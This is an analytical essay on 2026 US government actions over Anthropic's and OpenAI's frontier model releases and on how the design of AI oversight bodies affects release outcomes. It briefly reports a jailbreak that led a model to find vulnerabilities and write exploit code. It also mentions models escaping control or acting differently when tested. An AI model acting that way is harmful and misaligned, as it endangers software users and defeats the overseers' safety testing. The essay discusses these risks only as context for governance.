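On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of his letter seen by Bloomberg and described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

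The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy over the government's records, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

Lutnick did not specify a security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

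### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask of Fable and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also maintained that the technique had never been especially dangerous, because every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government does not seem to have published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it had other concerns.

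On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Under the terms, Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

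Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised government testers expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and significant computing power for testing and research. It described the list as a mix of existing work and "our new proposals", so it evidently drafted some of the terms itself. It is not known whether Lutnick had asked for those terms or would have accepted less, or who first suggested the new classifier. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific commitments remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

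### OpenAI's start with about twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the first release to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on 26 June.

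The administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to the staggered release because this seemed the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

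The general release followed on 9 July, after CAISI tested the model. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) mentions additional testing and meetings but no change to the model or its safeguards, so OpenAI may have changed only the timing. Axios's source described a "green light", but a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release.

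### A framework for participants only

By early August the administration had its voluntary framework, which only participants may read. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials wrote the draft and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it. At a White House meeting on 4 August, a larger group of companies reviewed what Forlini (2026) called the "current draft", so it may not have been final. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

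The usual roles are reversed here, because the government proposes terms and each company accepts or declines them. How much the government can demand therefore depends on what happens to a company that declines. Formally, such a company is free to release its models as it likes, which should protect it from harsh terms. But a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that would lose that goodwill by declining may accept much harsher terms.

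Protect Democracy sued for the text of the AI framework on 1 September. On 30 October the government listed 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order from May that the government cited as its record on legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a model.

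Officials said they withheld these messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. This suggests that the companies proposed names and officials could reject them but not add their own. That power is enough for a government that wants a narrower release. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows how many names officials rejected, if any. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still clearing customers two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

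### Voluntary review or licensing?

On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had created involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, arguing that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the arrangement "soft compliance" in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

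Anthropic did need a licence, at least to serve foreign users, and the requirement lasted 18 days. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the June order, but that is legally doubtful because Trump disclaimed licensing only under the order's section on frontier models and left the export laws unchanged. In OpenAI's case, no legal order is known. The White House was probably right that OpenAI needed no permission, but it is unclear what would have happened if the company had gone ahead anyway.

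The security case for intervening is serious. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend than secrecy about the test. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. Officials have replied that publishing the document would endanger national security and that it is still changing.

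Some critics want stronger powers with a firmer legal basis. On the day it withdrew the models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. It complained that Lutnick's order met none of these standards. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

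Another fear is that officials will use their power over releases to extract favours unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials making secret demands about what a model may say. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points to the administration's earlier retaliation against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), a federal judge in August struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights.

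There is no public evidence of such a demand in June. The undertakings in Lutnick's letter all concern security. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for joint research is less closely connected to the jailbreak, so it would be the term to examine under the courts' test for permit conditions. But Anthropic may have volunteered it, and because the details are undisclosed, the fear is neither confirmed nor refuted.

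### Why the outcome fits both command and a bare veto

Before 12 June, a veto over new releases would not have affected Fable, because the model was already on sale. The export controls changed the default from general sale to no sale, so Anthropic needed the government's consent to bring the model back. The licence requirement also let officials restore access piece by piece, as they did with Mythos, instead of choosing only between full access and none.

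Suppose that the first version of Fable stood at 0.9 on the release scale, and that the version with the new classifier stood at 0.8. The drop of 0.1 could have come about in two ways:

- The government's ideal point was 0.4 and it had only a bare veto. With a fallback of 0, it would accept anything up to 0.8, so Anthropic came back with 0.8.
- The government's ideal point was 0.8 and it had effective command, so it got exactly what it wanted.

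To tell the cases apart, an observer would need to know the fallback and how broad a release the government wanted, which Lutnick did not say. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout. If that put the real fallback at 0.2, a government with only a veto would have had to prefer a release of 0.5 to accept exactly 0.8.

In September, Lutnick declared that the administration trusted Anthropic again and told Axios, "They've done what we asked." This is some evidence of command, but negotiators usually ask for what seems obtainable, and a minister has reason to describe any settlement as a success. He also said it during a public reconciliation, two months after the event.

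GPT-5.6 is better evidence because the government said beforehand that it wanted the first release limited to approved partners. OpenAI had planned an open launch, as its chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time, but it did what the government asked. For the 13 days of the limited release, the outcome looks like command. But the government got it by making a proposal rather than refusing one. It is not known what the government wanted for the general release in July, or whether that release differed from the one OpenAI had planned.

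The two episodes show that the US government can get a frontier model off the market within hours, with no new law, and that a developer may then agree to a mere request. They can't show that the government had command, because that would take a pattern of releases that follow its wishes whatever the fallback is. Both episodes involved the same administration in the same month, and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. No company refused, so there is no defiance to compare with compliance. The record would also omit any release that a developer narrowed in advance to avoid a dispute.

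### How delay affected the bargaining

No figure for the companies' lost revenue seems to be public, but the losses were probably large. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Such losses can lead a developer to offer more when it has to guess what the blocking body will accept. Anthropic had to guess in June because the order came without terms. It later offered commitments that covered future models as well as the two in dispute, as a developer might if it wanted to avoid a second refusal.

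Complying delayed OpenAI's general sale by 13 days, while an order like Anthropic's might have delayed it by 19. If those days were all that mattered, OpenAI should have complied only if it thought the chance of an order was above 13/19, or about two in three. But an order might also have brought penalties, broken contracts and lost customers. If these were as bad as another 20 days without sales, the threshold would fall to one in three. The figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI couldn't know how long either delay would last. They show how a request can work without a threat, and they fit OpenAI's explanation that a limited launch was the quickest way to a full one.

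However, fear of an order can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI began briefing officials on GPT-5.6 around late May, before Lutnick acted against Anthropic. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect it.

The delay hurt the government too. While Mythos was offline, organisations could no longer use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Officials restored some of this access first, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable. This suggests that the government did not want the models gone and could not have kept refusing indefinitely without harming its own aims. Trump's June order had called for rapid deployment of the best technology and for American dominance in AI.

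A bargaining account explains a good deal, because each side had something to lose from a long dispute and each gave something up. But it can't establish that the refusal was strategic, since the government may have sincerely considered the original Fable too dangerous until its experts had examined it.

### Refusals without a settled aim

Several observers saw little strategy. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the policy as volatile and full of reversals. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals. PYMNTS reported that he blamed officials for dismissing the risks and therefore failing to prepare or hire the experts they needed.

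The sequence of events supports this account. In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar order because he worried that it might weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Ten days after he signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence, then withdrew it less than three weeks later. In August, the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce led the work together, with no single official in charge.

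If Anthropic's account of the tests is right, the government behaved much like a panel that can't judge what it is shown. It refused because of one alarming report and approved after its experts looked more closely. Lutnick explained the reversal by citing the risks the models "now" presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Now" could mean that the new classifier had satisfied the government, but it could equally mean that the government had learned the danger was smaller than it feared. In the latter case, the return of Fable was hardly a concession by Anthropic, because the government had moved towards the company.

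Improvisation explains only part of what the officials did, because their broad aims stayed the same from June to September. They wanted early access to the most capable models, tests of the models' cyber abilities, and a say in who used them first. Both companies gave them all three, at least for a time. But the officials seem to have lacked a settled view of how widely a tested model should be available, or of which weakness was bad enough to stop it.

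The government therefore most likely improvised the order against Anthropic and then bargained over the model's return. Its request to OpenAI, made when everyone had that order in mind, came closest to command. For the general releases, the evidence for command is weak, and it is unclear whether the government had a specific outcome it wanted. A reviewer without one can still delay or stop a release, and developers may find such a reviewer harder to satisfy than a strict one with known terms.

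## Which rules for AI oversight bodies keep a veto from becoming command?

When the US Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave no terms for their return. A law or a company charter can set such terms in advance. Whether a veto becomes effective command depends mainly on what the body may block, what happens after it refuses, whether it may set terms, and who can overrule it.

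### Existing bodies and laws

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto over releases. According to OpenAI (2025), an internal advisory group assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and the committee above it can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved. The committee's power over training is less clear. The Delaware Department of Justice says the committee oversees both development and deployment, but mentions only a power to halt releases. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on "safety and security", and that OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words.

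It is also unclear who could overrule the committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only member of that board who did not also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit board can reverse the committee's decisions or replace its members, the company's own directors can in effect overrule the committee.

Anthropic's board can stop a release or a training run, as company boards generally can, and it can also tell managers what to do instead, so it has command as well as a veto. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has no veto over models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees elect some of the directors, eventually a majority, and that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without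 the trustees' consent. The trustees can influence a release mainly by choosing directors who share their views.

Developers in the European Union do not need the AI Office's approval before a release. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If the developer offers its own commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer drafts these terms knowing that the Commission could impose its own restriction instead. These powers are closer to command than a bare veto is, although the developer can go to the EU's courts.

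California, New York and Illinois give officials no veto. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under all three laws, a developer can release a model without approval and face a penalty later. Not For Private Gain notes that after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, some critics accused it of breaking California's law with the model.

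California also penalises developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain complains that the framework OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with California's law omits an earlier commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability.

### Two proposals for stronger vetoes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could refuse training at each new level of computing power and refuse the internal use of a trained model. At each checkpoint, engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe,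 and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities has much less power. It can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department need not follow them.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose an "institutional veto" over research with military or surveillance uses. Universities, funders and conferences could halt the transfer or deployment of such work if it met a predefined trigger, such as a credible prospect of military use. A committee would decide collectively, and researchers could appeal.

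In the model that accompanies the proposal, a chain of six organisations can enforce only about 13 per cent of the responsibility for preventing a harmful use. The model assumes that a binding veto raises this to 100 per cent, so the increase is not evidence that a veto would work. Under the proposal, the communities that held the veto would also direct resources towards peace-oriented research, which would give them some command over the research agenda.

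| Body | What it can block | What follows a refusal | Can it set terms? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Releases, perhaps training | The release waits | Yes | Not public |
| Anthropic's board | Releases and training | Managers revise or drop the plan | Yes | Those who elect the directors, by replacing them |
| Anthropic's trust | Nothing directly | – | Only through the directors it elects | A supermajority of stockholders |
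| EU AI Office, through the Commission | Continued sale in the EU | The developer restricts or withdraws the model | Yes | EU courts |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing | – | The laws set general duties | – |
| Proposed AGI board | Training and internal use | The project stays at its checkpoint | Yes, by setting risk limits | Congress, by changing the law |
| Proposed institutional veto | Transfer and deployment | The transfer stops | Yes | An appeal body |

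### Refusing a training run

If the panel refuses a release, the developer loses sales but can still use the finished model internally, so some of the danger remains. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal a model, or it could escape control, before any release. Refusing the training run prevents these risks, but the panel then has to decide before anyone can test the model.

Refusing a training run may also put less pressure on a developer than refusing a release, unless its other plans depend on the run. A finished model loses value as competitors release better ones, but a training run can usually resume from a saved copy, and the chips can do other work in the meantime. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $10 million a day. Thirty idle days would cost $300 million, but the loss falls to $60 million if four fifths of the chips can do equally useful work elsewhere.

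A veto that comes only after training can discourage training if it becomes effective command. Suppose that training a model costs the developer as much as a release at 0.4 would earn, and that the panel's ideal point is 0.3. With a bare veto, the panel would accept 0.6, so the developer would profit from training. If the panel had effective command, the developer would expect only 0.3 and would not train the model. There would then be no release, although both sides would have preferred one at 0.45.

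A panel with command could solve this problem by promising, before training starts, to accept 0.45 unless tests reveal an unexpected danger. It needs the exception because some dangers first appear during training. But the panel could also use the exception to back out of its promise, so the developer will want some say in what counts as unexpected.

The rules for restarting a training run can matter as much as the rules for stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt training immediately. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, perhaps with a written justification within the hour. A junior employee's halt would therefore end unless others supported it.

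Once the board took over the case, restarting the run would require a supermajority. If that meant four of five votes, two members could keep the run stopped indefinitely and demand concessions for restarting it. Such a rule is reasonable where a mistaken restart could do irreversible harm. Requiring a new vote every few weeks would weaken the two members' position, but would also give their colleagues more chances to pressure them into agreeing.

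OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation in August 2026, as its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. If managers could restart the run on their own authority, the pause was voluntary and no outside body could veto the restart.

### Limiting a panel to technical safety

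Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the AGI board to technical safety. The board could halt a model but could not decide, for example, how to negotiate with a rival state afterwards. Like the courts' tests for permit conditions, this limit discourages unrelated demands but leaves the board in command of the release itself.

Limiting a panel to considering dangers can even make it stricter. Suppose its members would choose a release at 0.3 if they weighed a model's medical and economic benefits against its dangers, but 0.1 if they could consider only the dangers. Under a bare veto, the narrower remit cuts the release from 0.6 to 0.2. OpenAI's rules partly avoid this. When its directors decide on safety, they must ignore stockholders' profits and consider only the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so they can still count a model's benefits to the public.

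The boundary is also hard to enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no bright line separates technical safety from strategy, since fear of falling behind a rival could change how much risk the board accepts. Sahoo and colleagues say their veto would not restrict inquiry or publication, but they also suggest delaying some publications and letting affected communities block research projects. A panel can give a technical reason for a refusal it made on other grounds, so limiting its jurisdiction does little unless somebody can examine its reasons.

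### Written reasons and the burden of proof

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider what American law would demand of a government that licensed AI models. If courts treated a release as protected speech, the scheme would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. (Courts would not insist on these safeguards if they decided that the scheme was neutral about what models say.)

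Courts can also strike down an agency's rules as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or reached an implausible conclusion.

These requirements do little to stop a panel from commanding the release. A panel at 0.3 can write a clear standard that only a release at 0.3 meets, then cite that standard in every refusal.

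The outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that a release is safe, and whoever bears the burden must be 80 per cent sure. The release goes ahead if the government must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety. Mark and Scher's safeguards put the burden on the government, while Hastings-Woodhouse puts it on the engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. With the burden on the engineers, the board could therefore stop the project without finding anything wrong with it.

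Written standards go out of date quickly. Mark and Scher say White House officials can take 90 days to review a significant rule before the public sees it and another 90 after the public comments. With 30 to 60 days for comments, an agency might need seven or eight months, plus drafting time, to change a safety test that new models had made obsolete. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. They also argued that no agency yet had the authority to restrict frontier models in general, but nine months later the Commerce Department restricted two of them under export law.

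Companies can fall behind too. OpenAI's safety framework left the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update. Not For Private Gain found that when Astra reached that level, OpenAI had not yet made the update and was improvising the safeguards.

### Deadlines and approval by default

A deadline prevents a panel from blocking a release by never answering. But if silence counts as approval, the developer can also get a larger release. Consider a panel of four that needs three votes to act, whose members' ideal points are 0.2, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (full release). If the panel must vote to approve a release, the developer needs the vote of the member at 0.3, who will accept up to 0.6. If the panel must vote to refuse, the developer needs only two supporters to prevent a refusal. The members at 0.55 and 0.6 both prefer a full release to none,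 so the developer gets 1.

Short deadlines are hardest on panels with few resources. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own. If such a panel has 30 days to examine each complicated model, it might approve releases it does not understand, or refuse them all to be safe.

Even with a deadline for each answer, a panel can refuse every new proposal. A law could cap the number of refusals, but automatically approving the third proposal after two refusals would destroy the veto, because the developer could propose a full release three times and get it. A safer rule would allow only a limited release after the last permitted refusal, or send the dispute to another body.

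### Why slow courts offer little protection

A developer's right to sue limits a panel only if the court acts while the model is still worth releasing. Suppose a model will be commercially useful for 12 months and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning a court order for full release. If the case takes nine months, suing is worth 0.8 × 3/12 = 0.2 of a full release. The developer would rather accept a partial release worth 0.3 of a full one today, so a panel that prefers that partial release can get exactly what it wants despite the court.

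If the case takes only three months, suing is worth 0.8 × 9/12 = 0.6, and the developer will reject any terms below 0.6. The panel then gets no more than it would with a bare veto. Even this calculation overstates how much the courts help, because a judge who finds a refusal unlawful may only tell the agency to decide again, and the agency can then refuse for a better reason.

Under faster review, judges who must rule within weeks have less time to understand technical evidence and may defer to whichever side seems more expert.

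### What an override does

An override lets another body approve a release that the panel has refused. Cameron and McCarty solve this case for presidents and Congress. On the release scale, let the panel's ideal point be v and the override voter's be o, with a fallback of 0 and a developer that wants 1. The panel accepts anything up to 2v. If it refuses, the override voter approves anything up to 2o. Since a proposal passes if either of them accepts it, the developer proposes the larger of 2v and 2o, or 1 if that is less:

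release = min(1, max(2v, 2o)).

The developer therefore has to satisfy only whichever of the two is easier to satisfy. If the same person instead held a second veto, the stricter of the two would set the limit. With the panel at 0.3, the results are:

| Other body's ideal point | Release if it can override the panel | Release if it has a second veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
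| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

An override can leave the panel worse off than no release would. A release at 0.8 is 0.5 from the panel's ideal point, while no release is 0.3 away. The panel may still approve the release, because a refusal would be overridden.

The number of votes needed for an override determines which member is decisive. Suppose a nine-member company board has ideal points of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If five votes can overrule the panel, the member at 0.45 is decisive and the developer gets 0.9. If six are needed, the member at 0.35 is decisive and the developer gets 0.7. If seven are needed, the member at 0.25 is decisive, but the override makes no difference because the panel is easier to satisfy than that member.

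A strict override voter can still restrain a panel that has command. Suppose a panel at 0.3 has bound itself to refuse everything except 0.3, and the override voter is at 0.2. The developer can propose 0.4, which the override voter likes as much as no release, so the release rises to 0.4. With an override voter at 0.4, it would rise to 0.8, above the 0.6 that a veto alone would have allowed. People who are at least as cautious as the panel, such as a second group of safety experts, can therefore correct an overreaching panel without making its veto useless.

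This remedy works only against refusals. If the panel approves the release on condition that it stays at 0.3, an override voter at 0.2 prefers 0.3 to 0.4, so they will leave the condition in place.

### Several approvers and a guaranteed fallback

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an agreement between states that AI chips would enforce. A secure processor on each device would apply rules about what the chip may compute. In the basic version, every change to the rules needs a digital signature from every member of a small group, probably major states or blocs, so each member has a veto.

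Extra vetoes make releases stricter, but they make new safety rules looser, because the fallback is the existing rule. Suppose the current rules permit AI training up to 0.8 on a scale of risk. Five states have ideal points of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the strictest one drafts a new limit:

- if all five must sign, the lowest limit that can pass is 0.6;
- if four must sign, it is 0.4;
- if three must sign, it is 0.2.

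Aarne and Petrie warn that when every approver must agree, the most risk-tolerant one largely determines how much risk the system allows. Under the alternative, k-of-n approval, a change needs only k votes out of n. This makes stricter rules easier to pass, but a coalition could also use it against a single state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs 10 votes out of 15, six votes are enough to block it. If the total number of votes or the threshold were raised so that several states could each block changes alone, each would again have a veto.

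The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, so that nobody could keep running an old version. If the chips shut down when the rules expire, the fallback drops from 0.8 to 0, and every approver can threaten to stop everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case in which a state secretly disables the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign, crippling its rivals.

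One proposal would let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the old rules when negotiations fail. But if one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures reduces that risk but lets a smaller group block the extension. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could withhold their signatures to make demands of the third.

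A baseline rule set would limit how much an approver could gain by threatening not to sign. When the current rules expired, chips would still run small computations and perhaps some models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. For a state at 0.6, a complete shutdown is a loss of 0.6. A baseline at 0.3 would reduce that loss to 0.3 and halve the most that another approver could extract by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. They also expect major states to reject any system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

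Keeping the full veto over research may also be justified, since advanced AI could affect everybody. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating the chips used for research from those that run finished models. Approvers could then stop new development without switching off the AI systems that hospitals and businesses already use.

### Should a safety body say what would satisfy it?

Fortune quoted Kolter as saying that OpenAI's committee can request delays "until certain mitigations are met". OpenAI itself said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The wordings could lead to different practices. A committee chooses part of the product when it names the mitigations, but it can instead name its concerns and leave the developer to find a solution.

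If a panel never states its terms, the developer has to guess what it will accept, and the panel can keep changing them. But a panel that designs the safeguards usually knows the product less well than the developer's engineers do, and it later has to judge whether its own design worked. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a related concern, that people who manage a risk may be tempted to understate it, and would therefore have a separate team estimate it.

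A panel can avoid much of this problem by specifying the result it requires and letting the developer choose how to achieve it. Suppose a panel wants a release at 0.3 only because a broader one would be riskier. The developer could achieve the same level of risk with a release at 0.8 and a monitoring system that costs it 0.1. If the panel demands only that level of risk, the developer gets 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the panel is no worse off. Nuclear regulators set a required result when they ask for evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

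AI panels often can't do the same, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. A panel could instead describe the danger, say what evidence would change its mind, and name one safeguard it would accept, while promising to consider others. Developers in a hurry would often adopt the panel's example, so the panel would still design some of the product. That is probably less dangerous than refusing without explanation, which leaves the panel free to ask for more each time.
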